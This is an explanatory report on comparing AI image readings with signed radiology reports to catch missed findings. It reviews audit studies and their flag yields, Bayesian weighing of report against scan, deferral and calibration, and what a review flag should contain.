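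*MedErr-CT* (Kyung, Park and colleagues, 2025) covers six types of error in chest CT reports. A checker needs the image to find four of them: omitted findings, added findings, wrong directions and wrong sizes. The other two, wrong units and typing errors, are visible in the text. The best of eight open models was right 47.8% of the time when asked whether a report contained an error. Always answering "yes" would have been right 81% of the time, because that share of the reports contained one. The best model did about as well on typing errors (44%) as on added findings (43%), which suggests that it struggled with the task itself as well as with the images. These models are now old, so their scores are a poor guide to how current ones would do.

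### Detecting a conflict and deciding who is right

In the first of RAD-LINTER's four pairs, "no atelectasis" with a high score, the radiologist may have missed a collapsed area, or the classifier may have mistaken a shadow for one. Perhaps the radiologist saw a trivial amount and chose not to mention it. RAD-LINTER receives the same words and the same number in all three cases, so it must give the same answer. A better language model would not help, because neither the sentence nor the score contains the information needed to tell the cases apart.

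Settling the conflict requires more evidence. A second radiologist could look at the X-ray, or an earlier scan might show whether the shadow is new. A vision-language model could also re-examine the image, but the Seattle results suggest that it shouldn't be relied on. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted most of the incorrect edits, and Gemini 3 Pro rejected more of them but also disagreed with the radiologist on about a third of the real edits. A hospital that let either model rewrite reports automatically would risk replacing correct statements with false ones.

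## How many real errors do hospitals find by comparing AI readings with reports?

Hospitals that compare AI readings with signed reports usually find one overlooked abnormality in every 150 to 750 scans. The number of flags radiologists reviewed for each confirmed miss varied much more, from fewer than two in some studies to more than 100 in others. Such comparisons can catch liver lesions like the woman's. In a Chinese trial published in August 2026, a comparison of this kind led radiologists to 15 overlooked liver cancers, most about a centimetre across.

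### From scan to flag

Software compares an image classifier's scores with the report, as in RAD-LINTER, described earlier, but after the radiologist has signed it. If a finding scores high but the report denies or omits it, a radiologist checks whether it is a real miss. If so, the hospital can add an addendum and tell the treating doctor.

Some hospitals compare AI readings with reports within a day of the report. Most published studies are audits, in which researchers applied the software to scans that were months or years old. An audit can measure how often radiologists miss findings, but its results often come too late to help the patient.

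Developers usually limit which findings can trigger a review. Topff and colleagues tested software from the company Oxipit in which a possible nodule, pneumothorax or rib fracture could trigger one, but a worn spine could not.

### Chest X-rays

Topff and colleagues audited 25,104 chest X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, and the software flagged 5,289 of them (21.1%). A radiologist employed by Oxipit reviewed the flagged X-rays in under five hours, at about three seconds each, and judged that 47 showed a clinically relevant miss. The hospitals' own radiologists confirmed 35 of the 47. Of the 12 they rejected, seven showed nothing definite, three showed a finding that was already known, and two showed a finding that was unimportant.

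The first reviewer went through 151 flags for each confirmed miss, which took only about eight minutes. But nobody rechecked the 5,242 flags that the reviewer dismissed, and someone who spends three seconds on an X-ray could easily overlook the same faint nodule as the original radiologist.

Of the 35 misses, 25 were nodules, six were small pneumothoraces and four were consolidations. Many missed nodules turn out to be harmless. *Performance of a Chest Radiography AI Algorithm* (Kaviani, Digumarthy and colleagues, 2022) studied X-rays whose reports radiologists had later corrected. In 34 patients, the correction led to a chest CT for a nodule. Three of them had a biopsy, which found cancer in two. The other 31 nodules did not change.

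Bhatia, Morlese and colleagues (2023), in *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, audited X-rays and CT scans at an NHS trust in the English Midlands. Two senior radiologists reviewed each flag, and a third settled their disagreements. IBM Watson Health Imaging sponsored the study and supplied the software.

| Finding | Scans | Flags | Confirmed misses | Positive predictive value |
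|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 9,657 X-rays | 33 | 0 | 0% |
| Rib fracture | 9,864 X-rays | 36 | 2 | 5.6% |
| Lung nodule | 3,142 CT | 109 | 10 | 9.2% |
| Pulmonary embolism (a clot in a lung artery) | 2,131 CT | 52 | 6 | 11.5% |
| Widened aorta | 3,142 CT | 37 | 16 | 43.2% |
| Emphysema | 3,142 CT | 63 | 29 | 46.0% |

Some of the "misses" for the aorta may be differences in measurement, because there is no international standard for measuring most of its length. The researchers attribute the zero for pneumothorax to a lack of suitable outpatient cases.

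Bhatia and colleagues' data do not support their conclusion that their radiologists missed far less than the commonly cited 3–5%. They compared that figure, which covers errors of every kind, with the rate for one finding at a time. Their software was also set to detect only 50 to 65% of the findings it looked for. On CT, the reviewers confirmed 61 misses across just four findings, or about 1.9% of scans. Dividing the count for each finding by the software's sensitivity for that finding raises the total to about 113, or 3.6%. This assumes that no scan had two misses and that the software detects overlooked findings as easily as others. Overlooked findings are probably harder to detect, in which case the true rate is higher.

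### Emergency scans and unexpected clots

The largest programme with published results ran live. *Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes an American health system that used a commercial tool, Aidoc, to look for brain haemorrhage, pulmonary embolism and neck fractures on 111,674 urgent CT scans between March 2020 and September 2022. The software e-mailed the hospital's quality team only if three conditions held:

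- The radiologist had reported the scan as negative.
- Aidoc gave a high probability that it was positive.
- The radiologist had not opened Aidoc's result.

The team received 46 e-mails in two and a half years, or about one every three weeks, and 26 of them were about real misses. In 85% of cases, the hospital had documented the correction and told the treating team within 24 hours of the original report.

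Two audits covered only brain haemorrhage. In the first, Rao, Zohrabian and colleagues ran a classifier on 5,585 head CTs that radiologists had reported as free of bleeding (*Utility of Artificial Intelligence Tool as a Prospective Radiology Peer Reviewer*, 2019). It flagged 28, and three neuroradiologists agreed that 16 of those showed a haemorrhage. That is 0.3% of the negative reports. The published miss rate is 1.6% because it is a share of all the haemorrhages.

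The second study, *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* (Zia, Fletcher and colleagues, 2022), covered 2,916 head CTs at a trauma centre in Melbourne. Aidoc flagged 20. Ten were false alarms, six of them due to image artefacts, and one was unclear. The other nine did show blood, but in two cases a radiologist had described it in a separate report, and in three it was normal after an operation. That left four misses. For two of these patients, a later scan had already shown that the bleeding was gone. The hospital contacted the other two, and neither had lasting effects.

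Radiologists miss many more pulmonary emboli when they are looking for something else. In *Missed Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Wildman-Tobriner, Ngo and colleagues (2021) used software to check 11,913 body CTs that doctors had ordered for other reasons. The original reports mentioned 79 emboli, and the audit found another 49, so the radiologists had missed 38% of the known total. The share was similar in *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli*, which covers 1,534 heart CTs on which radiologists had missed ten of 22 emboli. Finding those ten required a second look at only 17 scans.

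At the Mayo Clinic, a smaller share of the flags were real errors. Yee's *AI boosts rads' identification of incidental PE on CT imaging* describes an audit of 14,453 outpatient CTs in which radiologists had found 218 emboli and the AI found 36 more, all small and far out in the lungs. The AI also raised 94 false alarms. If none of these matched a finding in a report, the comparison produced about 130 flags, 36 of them real errors.

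Fractures are another commonly missed finding. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* compares an AI with radiologists on 1,174 cases from before the hospital introduced the software. They disagreed in 182 cases. The AI was wrong in 109 cases overall, so if each disagreement was only about whether there was a fracture, the radiologists must have been wrong in at least 73 of the 182.

The teleradiology company vRad, whose radiologists read about six million examinations a year, runs a live programme that compares AI readings with radiologists' reports for six life-threatening conditions. Its chief medical officer writes in Radiology Business that the programme catches about 40 missed pulmonary emboli and two missed aortic dissections (tears in the wall of the aorta) each month. The article is also meant to promote the programme and recruit radiologists, and it doesn't state how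 many flags were false.

### Liver lesions and the LiON trial

Ridley's *AI speeds up peer review by flagging potential missed reads* describes an earlier search for overlooked liver lesions. Researchers at Duke University used AI to check one month of vRad's CT scans of the lung arteries, which usually include part of the liver. The software flagged 136 of roughly 2,700 scans, and radiologists confirmed 13 suspicious lesions that were missing from the reports.

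The trial closest to the woman's case tested LiON, a liver cancer classifier from Alibaba's DAMO Academy, Shengjing Hospital in north-eastern China and other institutions. Zhang, Li and colleagues published the results in *Large-scale AI-guided liver malignancy diagnosis* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026). They trained LiON on CT scans with contrast dye from 6,443 patients and tested it retrospectively on scans from 22,251. Its AUC for detecting cancer was 0.975 overall and 0.924 in patients with cirrhosis, whose scarred livers are harder to read.

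They then ran LiON live on the scans of 10,333 patients for two months. According to the trial's registration entry, China Medical University's *Interventional AI-Human Collaboration for Liver Tumor Diagnosis*, radiologists read each scan without the AI's output, and LiON analysed it separately. The results were ready for review the next day, according to a copy of the entry on Syfrah. A senior radiologist then reviewed each disagreement and passed difficult cases to a panel.

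| Result of the LiON trial | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients | 10,333 |
| Overlooked lesions found | 51 |
| Of these, malignant | 15 |
| Reports amended | 37 |
| Cases referred to a team of specialists | 22 |

LiON's AUC in the trial was 0.952, and its confidence interval was entirely above 0.900, which was the trial's main goal. The 15 overlooked cancers were a secondary result. They had spread to the liver from elsewhere in the body and averaged about 1 cm across, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI diagnostic model detects 15 missed liver cancer cases* (2026). They were faint or in unusual places. Zhao's *两个月发现15例漏诊，达摩院肝癌AI模型登上顶刊* (2026) describes a 65-year-old who had previously had bladder cancer. Liver function and tumour markers were normal, and the first radiologist reported only a calcification in the liver. LiON identified a metastasis, and the hospital corrected the report and recommended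 chemotherapy.

The effect on treatment is less clear. Xinhua implies that all 15 patients' treatment plans changed. Caixin's *如何在AI辅助下诊断早期肝癌？* (2026) reports that treatment changed immediately for four patients, which fits better with Zhang and colleagues' phrase "a subset of patients".

The trial's abstract, its registration entry and the news coverage don't include the number of false flags, which a hospital would need to plan the work. By a rough calculation, LiON would have raised about 500 false flags at 95% specificity, or 34 for each overlooked cancer, and about 100 at 99% specificity, or seven for each cancer.

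The trial also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether patients lived longer because of the AI. Some of the lesions might have been found without the AI, because a senior radiologist at this hospital normally reviews the first reader's report, and Zhao describes LiON's results as conflicting with the first reader's conclusion. A randomised trial of AI-assisted reading for liver cancer should give stronger evidence. According to Tundra Space's *A Multicenter Randomized Controlled Trial of AI-Assisted Reading*, it began in August 2026, is planned to include 40,000 patients and is due to end in December 2027.

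The woman's scan might not have qualified for the LiON trial. The trial accepted only patients whose livers had been scanned at least three times in one session, before and after dye reached the liver. Many hospitals scan only once for suspected appendicitis.

### A difference in 84% of scans

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Digumarthy et al., 2026) compared an AI's output with the reports on 650 chest CTs at Massachusetts General Hospital and found at least one difference in 546 (84%). A specialist reviewed these 546 cases and agreed with the original report in all but two.

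The 84% is so high because the researchers counted any difference in the number, size, type or position of the nodules. In 206 of the 546 scans, the differences concerned only minor nodules or details. The researchers classed the other 340 as involving nodules that could affect the patient's care, generally those of 6 mm or more. But their published examples of this group include a 2 mm nodule and a 4 mm one, so the true number of such scans is probably lower.

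The specialist may also have judged the reports too favourably. The specialist worked alone and could see both the AI's output and the original report, and many small differences in measurement have no clear right answer. Even so, a hospital that flagged every such difference would send radiologists 273 flags for each confirmed error.

### The studies side by side

The studies in this table are ordered by flags per confirmed miss, from fewest to most. The abstracts of the last two don't include a total number of flags.

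| Study | What the AI looked for | Design | Scans | Flags | Confirmed misses | Flags per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli* | Emboli on heart CT | Audit | 1,534 | 17 | 10 | 1.7 |
| Rao, Zohrabian and colleagues | Brain haemorrhage | Audit | 5,585 | 28 | 16 | 1.8 |
| *Cross-Check QA* | Three emergencies on CT | Live | 111,674 | 46 | 26 | 1.8 |
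| *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* | Fractures | Audit | 1,174 cases | 182 | At least 73 | At most 2.5 |
| Mayo Clinic, in Yee | Emboli on body CT | Audit | 14,453 | About 130 | 36 | 3.6 |
| Zia and colleagues | Brain haemorrhage | Audit | 2,916 | 20 | 4 | 5 |
| Bhatia and colleagues | Six chest findings | Audit | 13,006 | 330 | 63 | 5.2 |
| Duke University, in Ridley | Liver lesions | Audit | About 2,700 | 136 | 13 | 10 |
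| Topff and colleagues | Several chest X-ray findings | Audit | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 | 151 |
| Digumarthy and colleagues | Lung nodules | Audit | 650 | 546 | 2 | 273 |
| Wildman-Tobriner and colleagues | Emboli on body CT | Audit | 11,913 | – | 49 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues (LiON) | Liver lesions | Live | 10,333 | – | 51 (15 malignant) | – |

### Why the yields differ

The share of AI flags that radiologists confirm as misses varies widely by finding, even with the same software, hospitals and reviewers. In the Dutch audit, radiologists confirmed one miss for every 28 flags for pneumothorax, one for every 155 for nodules and one for every 439 for consolidation. A nodule on an X-ray is easy to confuse with a rib end or a blood vessel. Radiologists also miss some conditions far more often than others. The vRad article estimates that the company's radiologists miss 1% of aortic dissections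 and 49% of fluid collections around the spinal cord.

A stricter threshold produces fewer flags but leaves more misses undetected. Bhatia and colleagues' software flagged at most 69 of about 9,900 X-rays (0.7%), compared with 21.1% in the Dutch audit. Reviewing those flags would take little time, but they revealed only two misses. The Dutch software found about seven times as many misses per X-ray, partly because it also looked for nodules and consolidation.

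A programme finds fewer errors if radiologists can see the AI's output while they write the report. If the output prompts them to notice a haemorrhage, they report it, so there is no conflict to flag. That partly explains why *Cross-Check QA* found one miss in about 4,300 scans. The AI may have prevented many more errors than the 26 it is credited with. The radiologists in Digumarthy's study also had the AI's output, so they may have already considered and rejected many of its readings. Those in the LiON trial did not have it, so all the lesions they missed remained for the comparison to find.

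Vague or unusual wording in reports causes false alarms. Of the 109 nodule flags in the NHS audit, 65 arose because the language tool did not recognise terms such as "lesion", "nodularity" or "metastases". Without them, the positive predictive value for nodules would have been 23% instead of 9%. On the heart CTs, two of the 17 apparent conflicts were emboli that the radiologist had reported but the language tool had missed. These audits used older language tools. The small language model in RAD-LINTER would probably avoid many such mistakes, but not the flags caused by general phrases such as "known extensive disease".

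The yield also depends on what reviewers accept as a miss. The Melbourne audit's count could be nine haemorrhages, four unreported ones or two without a follow-up scan, and its headline figure uses the two. Topff and colleagues cite two earlier audits of chest X-rays that radiologists had reported as normal, in which reviewers found important misses in 2.4% and 11.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% in their own study. Most of the gap must come from how the X-rays were selected and how "important" was defined, because radiologists in the Netherlands are unlikely to be 80 times as accurate as those elsewhere.

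### Errors that the comparison cannot find

Comparing AI readings with reports cannot reveal a clot that both the radiologist and the AI missed. In the Mayo Clinic audit, radiologists re-read 1,400 of the roughly 14,100 scans on which neither had found a clot, and they found eight. If the 1,400 were typical, the full group contained about 81 missed clots, more than twice the 36 that the comparison found. Because this estimate is based on only eight clots, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 160.

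With those 81 clots included, the radiologists had detected 65.1% of all clots, the AI 66.9%, and the two together 75.8%. Yee calls these percentages specificity, but they are sensitivity, because they measure the share of clots detected. Adding the AI was worthwhile, but about a quarter of the clots were still missed.

Other hospitals could estimate how many findings both the AI and the radiologist missed by re-reading a random sample of unflagged scans. Ambrogio, Verdon and colleagues included such a sample in an audit of pulmonary emboli at a London NHS trust (*Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*, 2025). The AI in Kaviani and colleagues' study detected 96% of errors that someone had already corrected, but those errors are probably easier to see than average.

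Some conflicts never reach a reviewer. In *Cross-Check QA*, the software sent no e-mail if a radiologist opened Aidoc's result and wrongly rejected it. A tool that detects only pulmonary emboli would not flag the woman's liver lesion either.

A programme that checks only negative reports also misses overcalls. Suppose a radiologist mistakes a blurred vessel for an embolus, and the patient starts taking blood thinners. The AI correctly finds no clot, but the software ignores the case because the report is positive. A hospital could reverse the comparison and flag positive reports that the AI scores as negative. At the Mayo Clinic, those flags would have included 30 real emboli that the radiologists had found and the AI had missed. One case involved large clots in the central arteries, and a reviewer who trusted the AI would have removed a correct and urgent diagnosis from the report.

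## How should the report and the scan be weighed against each other?

Estimating how often the report and the scan are each wrong about a particular finding, then combining them with Bayes' rule, works better than always trusting the scan. Information theory supports trusting the scan over a summary of it only if the radiologist wrote the report from the scan alone and the AI can extract everything the scan contains, and both conditions often fail. In the example below, a negative report is probably right even when a good image model detects the finding, but the disagreement still justifies a second look.

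### Why the scan should win in theory

Suppose a disease changes what appears on a scan, and a radiologist writes a report from that scan and nothing else. Any information about the disease in the report must then have come through the scan. The data processing inequality expresses this as a formula. If D is the disease, S the scan and R the report, then

I(D; S) ≥ I(D; R)

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. According to Xie's lecture notes from Duke University, the two sides are equal exactly when the scan adds no information about the disease for someone who already has the report. The report on the woman's appendix doesn't meet that condition, because her scan also shows a liver lesion.

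Mutual information is an average, so it does not show which source is better for a particular decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) proves a stronger result. If someone could produce one source from another without knowing the truth, the original is "more informative", meaning that a person using it can do at least as well in every possible decision, however serious the different mistakes are. A radiologist's report written from the scan alone is produced this way, so an ideal reader would do at least as well with the scan as with the report, whatever the decision.

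### Where the two conditions fail

Radiologists rarely use the scan alone. They also draw on the patient's history, older scans and biopsy results, so a report can contain information that the current images do not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much some of this extra information helped 227 radiologists. When they could see the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, their probability estimates for chest X-rays moved 4% closer to the verdict of an expert panel. None of the patients had an earlier X-ray, so the experiment could not measure the effect of older scans, which are often the most useful extra evidence.

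An AI that received everything the radiologist had would meet the first condition, but it would still have to be able to read the images. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with an encrypted message. In theory, it contains as much information as the original text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. They therefore define usable information as the improvement in a reader's predictions when the reader gets the input:

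usable information = H(without the input) − H(with the input)

H is the average prediction error, on a logarithmic scale, of the best method available to that reader. By this measure, processing can create information, as when someone decrypts a message for a reader without the key or a radiologist writes a report for a model that reads X-rays badly.

Restrepo and colleagues tested GPT-5 and found that it was 67% accurate from the image alone and 83% accurate from the text alone. If its errors were evenly split between false positives and false negatives, those accuracies amount to about 0.09 and 0.34 bits of information, out of a possible 1 bit. GPT-5 therefore got almost four times as much information from the text, which probably included the radiologist's findings.

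*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that observers with different computing power can learn different amounts from the same training data. The balance between report and scan therefore differs for each model, and it should shift towards the scan as models get better at reading images.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines the two sources. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

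odds after both readings = odds before × likelihood ratio of the report × likelihood ratio of the AI reading

A likelihood ratio compares how often a result occurs in patients with the finding and in patients without it. It is sensitivity / (1 − specificity) for a positive result and (1 − sensitivity) / specificity for a negative result.

Suppose 5% of patients have a certain kind of lesion. The figures below are assumptions. The weak model's figures are based on GPT-5's 67% accuracy from the image alone, although that doesn't necessarily mean 67% sensitivity and 67% specificity.

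| Source | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 85% | 99% |
| Strong image model | 90% | 90% |
| Weak image model | 67% | 67% |

If the report is negative and the strong model is positive, the odds of a lesion are (0.05 / 0.95) × (0.15 / 0.99) × (0.90 / 0.10), or about 0.072, which is a probability of 6.7%. The next table gives the probability for every combination.

| Report | AI reading | Strong model | Weak model |
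|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 97.6% | 90% |
| Positive | Negative | 33% | 69% |
| Negative | Positive | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| Negative | Negative | 0.09% | 0.4% |

Only 6.7% of the strong model's flags are real misses, even though the model is right 90% of the time, because correct negative reports far outnumber missed lesions. Among 20,000 patients, 1,000 have the lesion, and radiologists miss it in 150 of them. The model detects 135 of those 150, but it also raises a false alarm for 1,881 of the 18,810 patients whose negative reports are correct. That makes 2,016 flags, of which 135 are real misses.

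When the report describes a lesion but the model finds nothing on the scan, which to trust should depend on how well the model reads scans. The positive report alone puts the probability of a lesion at 82%. If the strong model finds nothing, the probability falls to 33%, so the model is more likely to be right than the radiologist. If the weak model finds nothing, it falls only to 69%, so the radiologist is more likely to be right.

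Blackwell also gave a test for ranking two yes-or-no sources. It starts from a 50% chance that the finding is present and compares how far each source moves that chance. A positive report raises it to 98.8%, and a negative one lowers it to 13.2%. The weak model moves it to 67% or 33%, so the report is better for every decision. The strong model moves it to 90% or 10%. Its positive results are less convincing than the report's, but its negative results are more convincing, so neither source is better for every decision. Blackwell noted in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) that only the two error rates matter when there are two possible truths.

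A source that is worse for every decision can still be useful alongside a better one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging an AI by how much it adds to what the human already knows, which can be more or less than its value alone. Suppose a surgeon operates only if the probability of a lesion is at least 95%. The probability is 82% given only a positive report, 32% given only a positive reading from the strong model, and 97.6% given both, so the surgeon would need both to operate.

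### When the report and the model make the same mistakes

Multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the two sources make unrelated errors, but a faint lesion is hard for both the radiologist and the model to detect. If the strong model detects only half of the lesions that radiologists miss, it finds 75 of the 150 instead of 135, and the probability that a flag is right falls from 6.7% to 3.8%.

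The model's published sensitivity would not show this. It could still be 90% overall if the model detected 825 of the 850 lesions that the radiologists reported. If the model then found no lesion where a radiologist had reported one, that would be stronger evidence of an overcall, because the model rarely misses lesions that radiologists see. The probability that the lesion is real when the two disagree in this way would fall from 33% to 13%.

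Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists' errors were related to the AI's. Among X-rays with the same correct answer, radiologists who had not seen the AI's prediction gave higher probabilities when that prediction was higher. The Mayo Clinic audit of lung clots, described in the previous section, suggests that the effect can be large. The AI found 188 of the 218 clots that radiologists had reported (86%) but only 36 of an estimated 117 that they had missed (31%). The 31% figure is rough, but if the strong model found that share of missed lesions, its flags would be right only 2.4% of the time.

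Amin and colleagues call the failure to allow for shared evidence "correlation neglect". An extra source should never make people do worse on average if they can ignore useless information, but it can if they count the same evidence twice. For example, if a vision-language model copies its answer from the report, its reading has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should change nothing, however accurate the model is on other tests.

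People also combine the two sources badly. On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule adds the evidence from each source with a weight of 1. In the statistical model that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour, Agarwal and colleagues estimated a weight of 0.88 for the radiologists' evidence and 0.26 for the AI's. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

As a result, access to the AI did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of them. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, and the best combination of the two readings would have reached 0.88. A program could combine the readings this way consistently, but only if it had reliable figures for how the AI's errors overlap with the radiologists'.

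### Acting on a source and asking for a second look

A system that finds a conflict between the report and the scan must decide which to act on and whether to ask someone to look again. These two decisions are easy to confuse.

Agarwal and colleagues use a standard rule: treat a finding as present if its odds exceed the harm of a false positive divided by the harm of a false negative. When the report is positive and the strong model negative, the odds of a lesion are about 1 to 2. Treating the lesion as present is then the better choice if missing it would be more than twice as bad as a false alarm, even though the lesion is more likely absent than present.

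A second look is much cheaper than a wrong treatment, so it needs less evidence. It pays when

probability of an error × benefit of catching it > cost of looking

The table applies this rule to negative reports. The last column shows how many times greater than the cost the benefit must be.

| AI reading | Probability of a missed lesion | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 126 times the cost |
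| Weak model, positive | 1.6% | 63 times |
| Strong model, positive, shared errors (it detects half of the misses) | 3.8% | 26 times |
| Strong model, positive, unrelated errors | 6.7% | 15 times |

If catching a miss is worth 50 second looks, a flag is worth raising whenever the probability that it identifies a real miss exceeds 2%. The strong model's flags meet this threshold with or without shared errors, but the weak model's do not. A hundred flags would require 100 second looks and bring benefits worth about 335 looks with the strong model, but only 80 with the weak one.

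When the report and the model conflict, the report has a 93% chance of being right against the strong model and a 98% chance against the weak one. The strong model should therefore leave the report unchanged but flag the conflict. A system that only compared which source was more likely to be right would raise none of these flags and leave all 150 misses undetected.

The factor of 50 is also an assumption. One of the proofreading studies used $4.74 per minute for radiologist time. At that rate, a five-minute second look costs about $24, so catching a miss would have to be worth about $1,200 for the factor to hold. That is an average over all missed lesions, many of which are harmless. If only one in ten were a cancer and catching the others had no benefit, catching the cancer would have to be worth about $12,000. A full calculation would also include any unnecessary follow-up scans and the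 chance that the second reader misses the lesion too.

The same rule can help a hospital choose the model's threshold. Suppose a stricter threshold lowers the strong model's sensitivity to 70% but raises its specificity to 99%. Among the 20,000 patients, the model would find 105 misses instead of 135 but raise 293 flags instead of 2,016, and 36% of those 293 flags would be right. At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 50 to 1, the stricter threshold is slightly better. The looser one becomes better when the ratio exceeds about 57 to 1.

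The AI's agreement with a report can also reduce the number of rechecks. In this example, 18% of positive reports are overcalls. If catching one overcall is worth ten rechecks, a hospital without an AI should recheck every positive report. With the strong model, it could skip the reports that the model agrees with, because agreement lowers the probability of an overcall to 2.4%.

### Abstaining and deferring

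In abstention, also called selective prediction, a system withholds a model's answer when the model's probability for that answer is too low. Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a version for neural networks in 2017. A developer might set the system to answer only when the probability is at least 90%, which usually reduces errors but leaves some cases unanswered.

Learning to defer also accounts for who will handle the case if the model doesn't. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the idea to two papers. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras and colleagues proposed deferral to make the combined decisions of people and AI more accurate and fairer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag trained two parts together, one to predict the answer and one to decide whether to pass the case to an expert. The training penalises the model's errors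 when it answers and the expert's errors when it defers.

The two methods can therefore treat the same case differently. Suppose a model gives its reading of a faint shadow a 70% chance of being right. An abstaining system with a 90% threshold would withhold the answer. A deferring system would pass the case to the radiologist only if the radiologist's chance of being right was enough above 70% to justify the radiologist's time.

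When software checks a signed report, the radiologist has already given an answer. If the model abstains, nobody receives a flag and the report stands, just as if the model had agreed with it. Deferring to the original radiologist also changes nothing unless that person looks again. A deferral system for this task should instead estimate how likely a new reader is to find something the first one missed.

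Agarwal and colleagues tested deferral with a program that used the AI's prediction for each X-ray to assign the case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI's prediction. The program minimised the combined cost of diagnostic errors and the radiologist's time. If radiologists combined evidence perfectly, the best policy would be to automate some cases and give the rest to a radiologist with the AI's prediction. For the radiologists in the experiment, the best policy gave most cases to the AI alone or a radiologist alone.

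This result covers only chest X-rays and a classifier from 2019, and the researchers measured accuracy against a panel of five specialists. Still, it suggests that a hospital should test its whole procedure, including how radiologists use the AI's output, before showing every AI reading to every radiologist.

Tests of abstention in medicine have been discouraging. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews two from 2026, by Cocchieri and colleagues and by Machcha and colleagues. In these tests, abstention had almost no relation to accuracy, and models rarely abstained when it mattered clinically. Such a model would confidently raise many false alarms, and making it more accurate would not necessarily teach it when to abstain.

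### When a model's confidence is misleading

Both methods depend on the model's probabilities being well calibrated. If a model gives 1,000 findings a probability of 80%, about 800 of them should be present.

A model can be well calibrated on one group of patients and badly calibrated on another. Suppose the developers of the strong model test it on a set of scans, half of which show the lesion. A positive reading there is right 90% of the time, so "90% sure" is an accurate label. In the example hospital, where 5% of patients have the lesion, the same reading is right only 32% of the time, and only 6.7% of the time when the report is negative, so the label would mislead a radiologist.

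A model can also be well calibrated on average but overconfident about rare findings. Suppose it is 80% sure of each answer on 1,000 scans, 950 with common findings and 50 with rare ones. It is right in 80% of the common cases but only 30% of the rare ones. Overall it is right 77.5% of the time, which is close to 80%. But if it abstains only when it is less than 70% sure, it will answer all 50 rare cases and get 35 wrong.

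*OmniMed-Jev* cites a 2026 study by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which uneven calibration of this kind made abstention harmful for under-represented conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* also warns about conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers with a guarantee of how often the set contains the right one. In clinical use, this guarantee can be weaker than it appears because the patients or scans differ from those used to set it.

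The wording of the prompt also affects general models' answers. Restrepo and colleagues asked the same question about chest X-rays in four equivalent ways and measured how well each model's answers agreed, with 1 as perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.75 and the open model LLaVA 1.5 scored 0.39. An error rate measured with one prompt may therefore not apply to another.

### When nobody knows the error rates

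Hospitals rarely know these rates for each finding in their own patients and with their own radiologists, which is a serious objection to the worked example. The next table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the probability of a missed lesion when the report is negative and the strong model is positive.

| Assumption changed | Probability of a missed lesion |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
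| 1% of patients have the lesion, not 5% | 1.4% |
| 20% of patients have it | 25% |
| The report's sensitivity is 95%, not 85% | 2.3% |
| The report's sensitivity is 60% | 16% |
| The model's specificity is 80%, not 90% | 3.5% |

If the benefit is 50 times the burden, the flag is still worth raising in every row except the one for the rarer lesion. But several small errors can together make it not worth raising. For example, if the model's specificity is 80% and it detects only half of the radiologists' misses, the probability falls just below the 2% needed to justify the flag.

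The row with 60% sensitivity is probably closest to the woman's case, because nobody asked about her liver. A report that doesn't mention a liver lesion is weaker evidence against one than a report that explicitly says "no liver lesion", so a system should use a separate likelihood ratio for each, and another for hedged reports.

A hospital can decide whether flags are worthwhile without knowing all these rates. It can run the comparison for a while, have radiologists check every flag, and use the share of confirmed errors as the probability in the rule. That share already reflects how common the lesion is, how the radiologists write and how often they make the same mistakes as the model, though it depends on the reviewers being right. The audits in the previous section measured this share directly, and many found values much higher than 6.7%, mainly because their software raised far fewer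 false alarms.

The number of flags a hospital must check depends on how close the share that radiologists confirm is to the 2% threshold. If they confirm 13 of 200 flags (6.5%), the true share is probably between about 4% and 11%, safely above the threshold. If they confirm only three, the true share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 4%, so it might be above or below the threshold. For a rare finding, one hospital might need years to collect enough flags, and results from other hospitals would help only if their patients, scanners and reporting habits were similar.

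## What should happen once a conflict is flagged?

A radiologist should open the scan at the place the AI marked and decide whether the report is wrong. If it is, the radiologist should add an addendum and make sure the treating doctor knows. The AI should not edit the report. The content and timing of the flag matter a lot because radiologists often accept wrong AI advice and sometimes ignore correct advice. AI-drafted reports are a further problem because a model checking its own draft will usually find no conflict with the scan.

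### What a flag should contain

Suppose an AI compares the woman's CT with her report and detects the liver lesion. With a message such as "possible discrepancy, please review," a radiologist would have to review the whole scan again, but they could check the invented flag below in about a minute.

| Part of the flag | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Possible 9 mm low-density lesion | Tells the radiologist what to look for |
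| Location | Right lobe of the liver, slices 61–63, with a link that opens them | Avoids a second search of the whole scan |
| Wording of the report | No mention of the liver | Shows whether the report denies the finding or omits it |
| Sources the AI used | Today's CT and the signed report, but no earlier scans | Warns that the lesion may be old and already known |
| Certainty | Radiologists confirmed 12 of the last 100 flags for liver lesions | Gives a track record |
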